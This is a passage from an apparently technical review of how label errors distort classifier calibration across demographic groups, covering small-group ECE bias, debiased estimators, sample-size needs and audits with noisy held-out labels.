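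This variation doesn't raise the average share of flipped labels, but it can raise the average ECE, because errors in either direction add to ECE. If all members of a group have identical inputs and a true chance of 0.5, the distortion formula predicts no error, since flips in the two directions cancel. With 200 examples they cancel only roughly, and the recorded frequency differs from the true one by about 1.7 points on average. With 20,000 examples the average difference is 0.17 points. For a true chance of 0.95, the formula already predicts a distortion of 9 points. Random variation makes that distortion larger in some runs and smaller in others, so the average barely changes. Random variation in flips should therefore add error mainly where the true chance is close to 0.5.

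Having few examples is a bigger problem when correcting for the flips. If the flip rate r is known, the true chance can be estimated as (q − r)/(1 − 2r), where q is the recorded frequency. Dividing by 1 − 2r enlarges the sampling error in q. Near a true chance of one half, n labels with flip rate r carry only as much information as n(1 − 2r)² correct ones.

| | No flips | 10% flipped | 30% flipped |
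|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent number of correct labels, from 200 | 200 | 128 | 32 |
| Standard error with 200 labels | 3.5 points | 4.4 points | 8.8 points |
| Standard error with 20,000 labels | 0.35 points | 0.44 points | 0.88 points |

Flipped labels lose more information when the true probability is close to 0 or 1. If it is 0.95, 200 labels with 10% flipped give about as much information as 50 correct labels. With 30% flipped, they give only about as much as 7.

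By itself, this loss of information increases the standard error by the same percentage in both groups. But an error of 8.8 points in the small group could move many patients across a cut-off, while an error of 0.88 points in the large group is harmless for most purposes.

These explanations work for groups with hundreds of examples but are weak for some of the data Adebayo and colleagues used. The bank dataset has only two groups and roughly 227,000 training examples. Even if the smaller group made up 10% of customers, it would have more than 22,000 examples, and the standard deviation of its flipped share would be 0.2 percentage points. A larger percentage change in that group is more likely to reflect the shared model, the mix of clear-cut and borderline cases, or the starting ECE.

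### One model for several groups

Most classifiers use the same parameters for every group, and training chooses those parameters to reduce the average loss. A group with few examples contributes little to that average. Under squared loss, if every score in a group with 90% of the examples is 0.1 away from the best possible score, the average loss rises by 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.009. Scores in a group with the other 10% would have to be 0.3 away to raise it as much. Training can therefore leave much larger errors in groups with few examples.

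This is why Liu and colleagues' proven upper bound on a group's calibration error, measured against the recorded labels, is three times as high for a group with 10% of the examples as for one with 90%.

A shared model can also protect a small group with the worst labels in the dataset, because most of the training examples come from people with better labels. This protection requires that the model can't tell the groups apart. In the earlier example of 1,000 equally ill patients, doctors missed far more cases in group B, but the model without group as an input gave everyone a score only 0.06 too low, because B made up a tenth of the patients. If B made up half of them, the shared score would be 0.66, which is 0.14 too low.

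*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) reports this effect in medical images. In the experiment, 25% of the positives in one group were relabelled as negative, and ten disease classifiers were trained for each combination of dataset and group, then tested on the original labels. Where the model could not easily recognise the group from the image, it applied what it had learned from the other group, and accuracy for the mislabelled group mostly recovered. The easier the groups were to tell apart, the more accuracy the mislabelled group lost.

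#### A single cut-off favours the largest group

Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025) varied the size of the mislabelled group in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*. They trained a neural network to recognise dense breast tissue in about 192,000 mammograms, grouped by scanner manufacturer. For one manufacturer at a time, they took 30% of the patients in the less extreme of the two dense categories and relabelled their images as not dense. They then set a single cut-off for all manufacturers to give a 10% false-positive rate on a separate validation set. The table shows the share of dense images that the model detected in the mislabelled group, measured against the original labels.

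| Manufacturer | Share of images | No mislabelling | Mislabelled, cut-off set on correct labels | Mislabelled, cut-off set on labels with the same errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fujifilm | 2.7% | 0.923 | 0.750 | 0.728 |
| GE | 8.3% | 0.914 | 0.780 | 0.726 |
| Hologic | 89.0% | 0.915 | 0.898 | 0.518 |

When the cut-off was set using correct labels, the same rate of mislabelling did far more harm in the small groups. Stanley and colleagues suggest that the shared cut-off is the cause. The network could identify the manufacturer from the image, so it learned to give lower scores to dense images from the manufacturer whose images were mislabelled. When Hologic images were mislabelled, the cut-off fell along with their scores, because Hologic supplied most of the images used to set it. When Fujifilm images were mislabelled, the cut-off hardly moved, and many dense Fujifilm images fell below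 it. A small group can therefore lose more correct decisions even if its scores are no more distorted than a large group's would be.

The order reversed when the validation labels contained the same errors. Many dense Hologic images then counted as negatives, which raised the cut-off, and Hologic's detection rate fell further than either small group's had. Stanley and colleagues did not measure calibration, and they compared scanner manufacturers rather than demographic groups, but their results show that the group with the fewest examples is not always affected most.

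#### Fewer examples without label errors

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) changed the number of training examples and their labels separately, and kept the test sets unchanged. It used five tabular datasets and two sets of medical images. Its main measure was the gap between two groups' true positive rates, the share of each group's actual positives that a model identifies.

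Removing 80% of the disadvantaged group's training examples barely changed this gap. It rose from 0.08 to 0.09 between men and women in census income data, and from 0.01 to 0.03 in chest X-rays. Keeping every example but relabelling 20% of the group's positives as negative raised the gap to 0.21 in the census data and 0.09 in the X-rays. The effects were largest where group membership could be predicted almost perfectly from the other inputs, which agrees with the medical image results above.

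Ceccon and colleagues also combined the two changes. In six of eight comparisons with 20% of the disadvantaged group's positives mislabelled, the average gap was smaller when the group was left out of training entirely than when it was included. Most of these differences were within the variation between runs, so they don't establish that exclusion is better. However, the results suggest that adding examples with the same label bias may not help a group, because the model can learn the biased labels more precisely from the extra data.

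The contrast with Adebayo and colleagues depends partly on the kind of label error. A small group can benefit from a large group's better labels when the errors are concentrated in the small group, but not when uniform flips affect every group equally. The two studies also used different measures. A true positive rate depends only on which side of the cut-off each score falls, so calibration could worsen in a group with few examples while its true positive rate stays the same.

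### Memorised labels

Large neural networks can memorise the labels of individual training examples, including wrong ones. Yang Liu (2021), in *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise*, analysed how the damage depends on the number of similar examples in the data. For instance, ten nearly identical photographs of cats can be treated as one photograph with ten separately collected labels. If a network memorises all ten labels, its "cat" score for that kind of photograph equals the share of those labels that are "cat".

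Wrong labels on common cases do more damage in total, because those cases come up more often in use, but they are also easier to correct for. One standard remedy, loss correction, uses known error rates to adjust the loss so that its average over the possible label errors equals the loss on the true labels. For a model that memorises its training data, this amounts to solving the distortion formula for the true chance in each case, then setting results below 0 to 0 and results above 1 to 1.

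Suppose a case is truly positive and 30% of labels flip. With 21 copies of the case, the chance that most of the labels are wrong is below 3%, so the correction nearly always moves the score towards 1. With three copies, that chance is 22%. If two of the three labels are wrong, the correction moves the memorised score further from the truth, from 0.33 to (0.33 − 0.3)/0.4, or about 0.08. If only one is wrong, the correction helps, raising the score from 0.67 to 0.92.

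Liu proved that, in general, loss correction very probably reduces errors when a case has many copies and has a substantial chance of increasing them when it has few. A gentler method, label smoothing, trains on a blend of the recorded label and an even split between the classes. It does better than loss correction when most of a case's labels are wrong, because it pulls the score towards the middle instead of towards the wrong answer.

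Memorisation is a risk for a small group when its members differ from everyone else in ways that matter for the prediction. If women make up 5% of a dataset but their scans look like men's, each woman's scan has many near copies, so it is not a rare case. Memorisation is unlikely to be the main cause of the size effect that Adebayo and colleagues found. Logistic regression with a few dozen inputs is too simple to memorise more than 100,000 labels, and the neural network, which can memorise far more, was the least sensitive to flipped labels.

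### Noise-aware training

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that methods designed to tolerate label errors work better for larger groups. They tested three: MEIDTM, which estimates error rates that vary between examples; DivideMix, which treats examples with suspicious labels as unlabelled; and a loss function that limits the effect of wrong labels. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, converted into a yes/no problem with two artificial groups. The larger group's ECE held steady until about 25% of the training labels were flipped and became more sensitive above 30%. The smaller group's ECE was sensitive even at low flip rates.

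That conclusion relies on the smaller group being 30% of the data, which is doubtful. The design comes from *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022), which created groups by inverting some of the images. A setting called ε determines how many. Adebayo and colleagues set it to 0.15, which inverts 35% of one class and 65% of the other. If the classes are equally common, half of all images are inverted, and the groups are the same size. Even with unequal classes, the inverted share can't fall below 35%.

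The 30% figure equals 2ε, which Hall and colleagues use to measure how strongly class and group are linked, not a group's share of the data. Unless the experiment departed from the published procedure, it did not compare a large group with a small one. In that case, something else would have to explain the difference in sensitivity, and the test would not show that noise-aware training fails for small groups.

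Liu's result on loss correction is another reason to expect such a failure, and so is a result on methods that give each training example a trust score and discard the least trusted. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) found that these detectors tended to give lower trust scores to examples from rare classes, so filtering removed those examples faster. Calibrating the model behind the detector largely removed this tendency. The study covered rare classes, not small demographic groups, but if a model is less certain about a small group, the detector could give that group's correctly labelled examples low trust scores in the same way.

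Researchers have only recently begun to test the effects of label errors concentrated in small groups. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) introduces a test that corrupts up to 60% of the labels in minority subgroups and none elsewhere, and describes the problem as previously overlooked.

A small set of trustworthy labels may be enough to protect these groups. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) weights each training example by its estimated effect on performance in a high-quality target set. When the researchers added label errors to the training data, performance in the worst-performing group hardly fell. The method gave nearly all the mislabelled minority examples weights close to zero, and gave most of the correctly labelled ones more weight than examples from other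 groups. The experiment measured predictive performance, not calibration, but it shows that noise-aware training can distinguish correct labels from wrong ones in a small group when it has reliable examples to compare them with. The paper recommends spending more of a limited annotation budget on the quality of the target set.

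## Measuring each group's calibration on a held-out set

An auditor who suspects that wrong labels have distorted a model's scores can check each group's scores on a held-out set, which consists of labelled examples not used in training. We assume for now that the held-out labels are correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) is still hard to compare between groups, because chance tends to make it higher in a small group than in a large one, even when the model is equally well calibrated for both.

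### Preparing the comparison

The auditor should set the held-out examples aside before training starts and split the data by person, not by record. Otherwise a patient with five scans could have three in the training data and two in the held-out set, and the model would look better than it is.

Small groups may need to contribute a larger share of their members to the held-out set. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* argues that having enough of each group in that set is at least as important as having enough in the training set. Holding out extra members of a group is safe if the auditor picks them at random and reports each group separately. But picking extra positives raises the share of positives at every score, which makes a calibrated model's scores look too low. In *meval*, which describes software for comparing a model's performance across groups, Sutariya and Petersen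 (2025) built a chest X-ray test set with 35 positives per disease and racial group where the data allowed. That suits the measures they reported, which do not depend on the share of positives, but it would distort a calibration curve.

The next step is to write down the groups, bins and measures before looking at any results. An auditor who tests 41 groups at the usual 5% level will find about two "significant" differences on average even if the model treats all the groups alike. Choosing which groups to test after seeing the results also produces false findings. For cases where nobody knows in advance which groups matter, *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking* (Dominique, Lam and colleagues, 2025) uses a test that divides the held-out data in two. Models fitted to the first part predict where the scores are wrong, and the test checks those predictions on the second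 part.

All groups should have the same bin edges, so that their curves cover the same score ranges. Each bin also needs enough people from the smallest group. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* uses a minimum of ten examples per bin, which is low because if five of ten people are positive, the standard error of that share is 0.16.

### Curves, signed error and absolute error

For each group, the auditor draws a calibration curve with one point per bin and an interval around each point. Without intervals, a small group's curve is easy to misread. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* shows this with 100 simulated samples of 100 covid-19 patients, about 43 of whom deteriorated. The model was perfectly calibrated because the outcomes were generated from its own scores, yet the 100 curves scattered widely around the diagonal.

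Two numbers then summarise each curve. The signed error is the group's mean score minus its share of positives, so it is negative when scores are too low on average. The absolute error is the ECE, which ignores direction. An audit needs both, because scores too high in one range and too low in another cancel in the signed error. *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* reports signed errors near zero for Black, White, male and female patients, but an average absolute error of 0.015 for Black patients and 0.008 to 0.012 for the other groups. Small samples inflate absolute error, but the study describes its Black subgroup as large, so sample size is unlikely to explain the difference.

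The signed error has a simple standard error. If the model is calibrated, it is

√(v / n),

where n is the number of people in the group and v is the average of s(1 − s) over their scores. With scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, v is about 0.17, so the standard error is 0.041 for 100 people and 0.009 for 2,000. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way.

The bootstrap gives intervals for almost any measure. A program draws n people from the group at random, allowing repeats, recalculates the measure, and does this thousands of times. The interval spans the middle 95% of the results. If one person contributes many records, the program must draw people rather than records, or the interval will be too narrow.

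To compare two groups, the auditor subtracts one signed error from the other and calculates an interval for the difference. Checking whether the two groups' separate intervals overlap is too strict a test. Signed errors of 0.00 and 0.06, each with a margin of 0.04, have overlapping intervals, but their difference of 0.06 has a margin of 0.057, so its interval excludes zero. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* favors reporting each group's interval separately and letting an expert in the field decide how large a difference matters. An audit can do this and also report the interval for the difference.

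Comparing every pair of groups is unmanageable, since 41 groups form 820 pairs. Sutariya and Petersen instead test each group once, against people who differ from it on every characteristic that defines it. They also apply the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter threshold when there are more tests. With 41 tests, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/41, or about 0.001, to count as significant.

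### Why ECE runs high in small groups

Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated and ten people in a bin each have a score of 0.5. Five positives are the most likely result, but four or six are common, and either gives an error of 0.1. Averaging the signed errors lets bins with too many positives offset bins with too few. ECE averages the absolute values, so these chance errors don't cancel.

For a calibrated model, the error in a bin of nₖ people has a standard deviation of √(s(1 − s)/nₖ), and the average absolute value of a normally distributed error is 0.8 times its standard deviation. With scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and K equally filled bins, the average ECE is therefore about

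0.32 × √(K / n).

The table applies this to ten bins. The true calibration error is zero in every row.

| People in the group | People per bin | Average ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 500 | 50 | 0.045 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 0.022 |
| 20,000 | 2,000 | 0.007 |

An auditor comparing the groups of 100 and 2,000 would report that the model's calibration error was more than four times as high for the smaller group.

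Real miscalibration reduces this inflation. Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*, call the effect folding, because taking absolute values folds the negative half of the distribution of errors onto the positive half. If the true error at some score is e and its estimate has a standard error of σ, the average absolute estimate is

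σ√(2/π) × exp(−e²/2σ²) + e × [2Φ(e/σ) − 1],

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. When e is zero, this equals 0.8σ. When e is several times σ, almost nothing folds and the formula gives e.

Suppose the scores are 0.05 too high throughout both groups. The group of 2,000 then has an average ECE of 0.051, close to the true value of 0.05. The group of 100 has an average ECE of 0.109, barely above the 0.100 it would have under perfect calibration. ECE also varies by about 0.024 between samples of 100, so we cannot use it to distinguish the 0.05 error from perfect calibration in a group that small.

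### Group gaps that were not real

The bias affects real audits. In *Towards Unraveling Calibration Biases in Medical Image Analysis*, Ricci Lara, Mosquera and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to recognise malignant skin lesions from photographs. The dataset recorded skin tone for 1,494 images and had about 20 times as many light-skinned cases as dark-skinned ones. Over 25 training runs, the network separated malignant from benign lesions about equally well in both groups, but several calibration measures, including ECE, were significantly worse for dark skin. When the researchers reduced the number of light-skinned test images to match the number of dark-skinned ones, the differences disappeared.

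Smaller samples also make real differences harder to detect, as Ricci Lara and colleagues point out, so the gap's disappearance alone doesn't prove that it was false. Their comparison of the full light-skinned test set with a random subset of itself is more convincing. Most calibration measures differed significantly between the two, although the model and the population were the same. In artificial data with known probabilities, a perfectly calibrated model likewise had a higher ECE on a tenth of the test set than on all of it, and the difference shrank as the model's calibration worsened.

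These results show that sample size could have produced the gap, but not that the network was equally well calibrated for both groups. A 20-to-1 ratio implies roughly 70 images of dark-skinned people in the dataset, and a five-way split would leave about 14 in each test set. With so few images, a large real difference in calibration could easily go unnoticed.

Biswas (2026), in *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, traced false gaps in ECE to a different cause, the way tied scores were assigned to bins. The study audited software that estimates the probability that a video frame is a deepfake, an AI-made or manipulated image of a person. An earlier version of the paper had reported significant differences in ECE by gender, age and skin appearance. To fill the bins equally, the binning program sorted the frames by score and cut the list into equal parts. But adjusting the scores had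 left many frames with identical values, and the program kept tied frames in their original order. Where the data listed real and fake frames in separate blocks, some bins received only real frames and others only fake ones.

The resulting error can be large. In one dataset 83.0% of the frames were fake, so a constant score of 0.838 should have had an ECE of 0.008, but the faulty calculation gave 0.268. After Biswas broke ties at random, the ECE for middle-aged people fell from 0.115 to 0.066, and no difference between groups remained significant. Auditors can check for this fault by shuffling the rows and recalculating ECE. If it changes noticeably, the program is handling ties badly.

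### Remedies and their costs

Cutting every group to the same size removes most of the false gap in ECE, and averaging over many random cuts reduces the random variation. But cutting also shrinks real gaps. If the scores are perfectly calibrated for a group of 2,000 and 0.05 too high for a group of 100, cutting the first group to 100 gives average ECE values of 0.100 and 0.109, a difference of 0.009 instead of the true 0.05.

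Using fewer bins lowers the bias, which grows with √K, but errors in opposite directions can cancel out within a wide bin. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022) simulated data with a known calibration error, resembling the outputs of ten image classifiers. Equal-mass bins, which hold equal numbers of examples, gave less bias than equal-width bins, because most scores were close to 1 and the lower equal-width bins were nearly empty. Equal-mass bins need care with tied scores, and if the auditor fills them separately for each group, they no longer cover the same score ranges across groups.

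Debiased estimators subtract the expected effect of chance. This is easiest with squared errors, because the average squared estimate equals the true squared error plus the variance of the estimate. If seven of ten people in a bin with a mean score of 0.5 are positive, the squared error is 0.2² = 0.04. The estimated variance is 0.7 × 0.3/9 = 0.023, and subtracting it leaves 0.017. Averaging such values over the bins and taking the square root gives a debiased calibration error. It weights large errors more heavily than ECE does, so the two numbers are not interchangeable.

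Roelofs and colleagues also proposed using the largest number of equal-mass bins for which the share of positives still rises from each bin to the next. This "sweep" had the lowest bias for realistic, somewhat miscalibrated models, while the debiased estimator did better for perfectly calibrated ones. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* combined the two methods, which gave less bias in simulations than either alone.

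For absolute errors, Sadatsafavi and colleagues tested four corrections. The simplest kind subtracts the amount of folding that would occur if the measured error were the true one. It usually removes too little, because folding is strongest when the true error is near zero and the measured error is further from zero. Global inversion, which removed the most bias overall, shrinks all the measured errors by the same factor until the folding formula reproduces the measured average.

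In one study, researchers used data on 40,830 heart attack patients from a clinical trial. They trained a model on 8,830 of them to predict death within 30 days, then measured its average absolute error on random samples of the rest, repeating this 100 times. They measured the error with a smooth calibration curve instead of bins.

| Held-out patients | Uncorrected error | Corrected error |
|---|---|---|
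| 500 | 0.0130 | 0.0067 |
| 2,000 | 0.0071 | 0.0041 |
| 8,000 | 0.0048 | 0.0033 |
| 32,000 | 0.0044 | 0.0039 |

The model and the patient population were the same throughout, so the fall from 0.0130 to 0.0044 is almost entirely due to bias. The correction removes most of this bias, but it helps much less with a single estimate. In simulations of miscalibrated models, it cut the average bias from 0.0087 to 0.0024, but the typical distance between the estimate and the truth fell only from 0.0127 to 0.0124. With another way of smoothing the curve, that distance grew by 10%.

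Bootstrap intervals do not remove the bias and can make it worse, because each resample adds scatter to what is already in the data. For a perfectly calibrated group of 100 with ten bins, the resampled ECE values average about 0.14, when the true value is zero. The interval also practically never includes zero, because an average of absolute errors is almost always positive. Sadatsafavi and colleagues suggest applying their correction within each resample, which allows values of zero, but they leave the reliability of such intervals to future work.

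A simulation avoids this problem. It draws an artificial outcome for each person in the group, positive with probability equal to that person's score, then calculates the group's ECE with the same bins. Repeating this thousands of times gives the range of ECE values that a perfectly calibrated model would produce for a group with that size and those scores. A measured ECE inside this range is not evidence of miscalibration.

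The calibration intercept and slope avoid absolute values altogether. They come from fitting

ln(p / (1 − p)) = intercept + slope × ln(s / (1 − s))

to the held-out outcomes, where p is the chance of a positive at score s. Perfect calibration gives an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. A slope above 1 means that scores are too close to the middle, which is the pattern that uniform label flips produce. The earlier example of 10% flips, in which true chances of 0.05 and 0.95 became scores of 0.14 and 0.86, corresponds to a slope of 1.6. Missed positives mainly raise the intercept. The drawback is that two numbers cannot describe every curve, and a bend in the middle may leave both nearly unchanged.

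The Brier score has no small-sample bias of this kind, but it doesn't measure calibration alone. A model that predicts the group's base rate for everyone in each group is perfectly calibrated, yet its Brier score is 0.25 in a group where half are positive and 0.09 in a group where a tenth are. Ricci Lara and colleagues isolated calibration by adjusting the predictions with a logistic curve fitted to separate data and measuring how much the Brier score improved. Sample size had little effect on this improvement, although the method only detects errors that a logistic curve can correct.

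The signed error, with its interval, is the best first measure for comparing groups because it is free of this bias and shows the direction of the error. The curves and a debiased absolute error can then reveal errors that cancel out in the signed error.

### How many examples a small group needs

Before looking at the labels, an auditor can calculate the smallest gap in signed error that the data could reliably reveal:

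smallest detectable gap ≈ 2.8 × √(v₁/n₁ + v₂/n₂),

where v₁ and v₂ are the averages of s(1 − s) in the two groups. The factor 2.8 gives an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The next table uses it to find how many held-out examples the smaller group needs when scores are spread evenly in both groups.

| True gap in signed error | Larger group has 20,000 | Larger group has 2,000 |
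|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 130 | 140 |
| 0.05 | 540 | 710 |
| 0.02 | 3,900 | No number is enough |

In the last case, chance variation in the larger group alone is too great. Testing many groups raises the number of examples needed. With 41 tests and the strictest Holm–Bonferroni threshold, the auditor needs about twice as many.

A small held-out sample from a group can reveal a large calibration error. In the earlier example of missed heart disease, the model gave group B's patients a score of 0.56 when their true chance was 0.80. With 100 held-out patients, the standard error of the observed disease rate is 0.04, so an error of 0.24 would be unmistakable.

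Checking calibration within individual score bins takes more data. To detect a gap of 0.10 in a single bin near a score of 0.5, the smaller group needs about 200 people in that bin, or 2,000 across ten equally filled bins, even if the other group is very large. Using ECE to detect miscalibration of any shape also takes a lot of data. Roelofs and colleagues found that detecting a calibration error of 2% took more than 10,000 examples, and that with fewer than 500 examples, only errors above 10% could be detected.

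Medical statisticians often count events, meaning positive outcomes, instead of people. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, recommended at least 100 events and ideally 200 or more. The calibration slope is still uncertain with that many events. In simulations of a well-calibrated model for blood clots, *External validation of clinical prediction models* found that the 95% interval for the slope averaged 0.46 in width with about 100 events and 0.33 with about 200. An audit by group needs that many events in each group, and could then detect the slope of 1.6 from the flipping example but not a slope of 1.1.

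The two case studies in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* show why the size of the test set matters. The first predicted reoffending among 4,652 young people in Catalonia and kept a fifth of them for testing. Even after groups with fewer than 100 test members were excluded, the intervals were so wide that the results supported almost no reliable conclusions about fairness. The second predicted depression from a national registry, with roughly 160,000 people in the test set and at least 2,000 in each group. Calibration was clearly worse for some groups than for others, and these tended to be the smaller groups. Small-sample bias is unlikely to explain that pattern, because the study used the paper's debiased measure and all the groups were large.

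Whether a gap between groups is statistically significant depends on its size and on the smallest gap the data can reveal. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) tested for gaps in error rates, not calibration, across 15 patient characteristics and 16 simulated diseases. For each characteristic, it counted the diseases with a significant gap. This count had a correlation of 0.56 with the size of the gap, and 0.78 with the size of the gap divided by the smallest detectable gap.

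A gap that is not statistically significant may therefore still be large. In the corrected deepfake audit, the age group with the worst calibration had an ECE 0.045 above the overall value, with a 95% interval from −0.018 to 0.062. That interval includes both zero and a substantial gap, and Biswas concludes that 70 people are too few to tell which is correct. To show that a gap is unimportant, an auditor must first choose the largest acceptable gap, then find that the whole interval falls within that limit.

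### Measuring the effect of the label errors

An auditor can't tell from a calibration gap alone what caused it. To measure how much label errors contribute, the auditor trains two models that differ only in their training labels, one with the errors and one without, and compares them on the same held-out set. Adebayo and colleagues did this by flipping labels that they took to be correct. When the label errors are real, the auditor needs a corrected copy of the labels to train the second model.

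Using the same held-out people for both models makes the comparison much more precise. The signed error is the mean score minus the share of positives, and that share is the same for both models, so it cancels when the auditor subtracts:

change in signed error = mean score with label errors − mean score without them.

In a group of 100, the signed error has a standard error of about 0.041. If the label errors change individual scores by amounts with a standard deviation of 0.05, the standard error of the average change is only 0.005. The auditor can calculate the average change without the held-out labels, and needs them only to tell whether the scores moved towards the truth or away from it.

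Changes in ECE don't have this advantage. Suppose label errors raise the true calibration error from 0.02 to 0.05 in both groups. With ten bins, the average ECE rises from 0.028 to 0.051 in a group of 2,000, but only from 0.101 to 0.109 in a group of 100. The same increase in true error appears as an 82% rise in ECE in the large group and a 7% rise in the small one. Because this bias shrinks percentage changes in small groups, it can't explain why Adebayo and colleagues saw larger ones in the smallest groups. Chance could contribute, since percentage changes vary more in small groups.

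The auditor should train many pairs of models, because training involves random choices, such as a neural network's starting values and the order in which it sees the examples. Each pair should have its own seed, a number that fixes these choices, and both models in the pair should use it. In a flipping experiment, the auditor should also flip a new random set of labels for each seed. Subtracting the large group's change from the small group's change within each pair gives one estimate of the unequal effect per seed. If these estimates have a standard deviation of 0.02, the average over 20 seeds has a standard error of 0.0045.

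It also helps to train pairs of models on the correct labels with different seeds. The differences within each pair show how far a group's calibration moves when no labels change. If flipping 5% of the labels moves it no further, the experiment has not detected an effect.

Training more models with different seeds reduces only the uncertainty that comes from training. If the held-out set contains 100 people from a group, the results still depend on which 100 they are. To include this uncertainty, the auditor can bootstrap the held-out people, using the same resample for every model, and recalculate the average difference each time.

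## When the held-out labels are also wrong

Most held-out sets are random samples of the dataset that supplied the training examples, so the same doctors, police forces or annotators produced both sets of labels, with the same kinds of mistake. An audit that uses these labels can find a calibration gap that doesn't exist or miss one that does. Correcting the audit requires an estimate of each group's label error rates, which one set of recorded labels is not enough to provide.

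### How label errors reverse the result

In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, doctors miss 5% of the sick patients in group A and 30% in group B, and the model that doesn't use group as an input scores everyone 0.74. Suppose an auditor tests this model on new patients diagnosed by the same doctors.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Share truly positive | 0.80 | 0.80 |
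| Share with a positive recorded label | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| True signed error | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| Signed error on the recorded labels | −0.02 | +0.18 |

The model appears to overrate group B by 0.18, although it actually underrates B by 0.06. Its error also appears to differ by 0.20 between the groups, when the true error is the same for both.

For a group in which a share μ of people are truly positive, with miss rate m and false-alarm rate a,

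signed error on the recorded labels = true signed error + mμ − a(1 − μ).

Misses make scores look too high and false alarms make them look too low. In group B, the misses add 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.24 to the measured error, enough to reverse the sign of a true error of −0.06.

A larger held-out set narrows the confidence interval but leaves it centred on the wrong value. The 95% interval for the apparent error runs from 0.08 to 0.28 with 100 of B's patients and from 0.17 to 0.19 with 10,000, and neither interval contains the true value.

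### Why a model that has learned the errors looks calibrated

A well-fitted model's scores match how often the recorded training labels are positive, including labels that are wrong. If the held-out labels have the same error rates as the training labels, the scores match them too, and the measured calibration error is zero no matter how high those rates are.

Wrong held-out labels can make a corrected model look worse than the faulty one. Suppose the hospital corrects its training labels and retrains the model that takes group as an input, and its score for group B's patients rises from 0.56 to the correct value, 0.80. Measured against the old held-out labels, the new model appears to overrate group B by 0.24, so an auditor using those labels would prefer the faulty model.

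### Flipping the test labels

Adebayo and colleagues measured how much errors in test labels alone can distort an audit. They kept each trained model fixed, randomly flipped up to 30% of the test labels, and compared each group's ECE with its value on the original labels, so any change in ECE was measurement error. In all six tasks, ECE changed by a larger percentage in the smallest group than in the largest. On one income prediction task, flipping 10% of the labels changed ECE by at least 20%. Flipping training labels affected the smallest groups more than flipping test labels did.

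Adebayo and colleagues attribute the difference between groups to size, because a few flips can matter a lot in a small group, but the expected effect of uniform flips doesn't depend on size. Their version of ECE compares confidence with accuracy, and flipping a share r of the labels changes an accuracy of c to r + (1 − 2r)c. If a model is right about 80% of the examples in a bin, 10% flips lower its measured accuracy to 74%. With a confidence of 0.83, its calibration error rises from 0.03 to 0.09, while with a confidence of 0.77 the error stays at 0.03, because the confidence was 0.03 too low and is now 0.03 too high. The percentage change in ECE therefore depends heavily on the model's accuracy and confidence in each group, and the experiment doesn't separate these from the effect of size.

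The experiments flipped either training labels or test labels, so the results don't cover the case in which both sets contain the same errors and the distortions cancel.

### Why one set of recorded labels is not enough

In group B, 56% of patients have a positive recorded label. This would happen if 80% were ill and doctors missed 30% of them, if 70% were ill and doctors missed 20%, or if 56% were ill and doctors missed nobody. Collecting more labels of the same kind wouldn't help an auditor tell which is true.

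Knowing the scores doesn't determine the true ECE either. Hanada and Futami describe a model whose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At score s, the share of recorded labels that are positive is 0.35 + 0.3s. The same recorded data are consistent with a true ECE of 0.125 if both error rates are 20%, 0.156 if both are 10%, and 0.175 if all the labels are correct.

Methods that use a single set of labels therefore need an extra assumption. *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) relies on prototypes, which are examples that clearly belong to one class. Among patients who are certain to be ill, the share with a positive recorded label is 1 − m, where m is the miss rate. Group B has no such patients, because everyone in it has a true 0.80 chance of being ill. If we treated group B's patients as prototypes anyway, we would take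 their share of positive labels, 0.56, as 1 − m and estimate the miss rate at 44% instead of 30%.

Confident learning, the method that Northcutt and colleagues used to flag suspicious labels, starts from a model's scores on examples it did not train on. It averages the "positive" scores of examples recorded as positive to get a threshold for that class, and does the same for negatives. A recorded negative whose "positive" score reaches the positive threshold counts as a likely missed positive. Scaling these counts to match the number of recorded labels in each class gives the estimated error rates. The method assumes that errors depend only on the true class and that the scores separate the classes well.

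When labels are biased, sharing thresholds between groups can make the estimate badly wrong. In the example, the model that takes group as an input scores A's patients 0.76 and B's 0.56, and the positive threshold is about 0.74. All of B's patients fall below it, so the method finds no misses in B. They reach the negative threshold, so it counts B's 56 correct diagnoses as false alarms. Li and colleagues designed a version of confident learning that treats each group separately, but in this example even separate thresholds would give a miss rate of 44% for B, because all of B's patients have the same score.

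*Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) also uses a single set of labels and assumes that errors depend only on the true class. It cites evidence that this assumption works in practice even when errors vary between examples. An auditor looking for label bias still needs separate estimates for each group, preferably checked against better labels.

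### Relabelling a random sample

The most direct way to estimate the error rates is to have experts relabel a random sample from each group. Suppose experts examine 100 of B's patients and the counts match the expected values exactly.

| | Experts find the disease | Experts find no disease |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded as positive | 56 | 0 |
| Recorded as negative | 24 | 20 |

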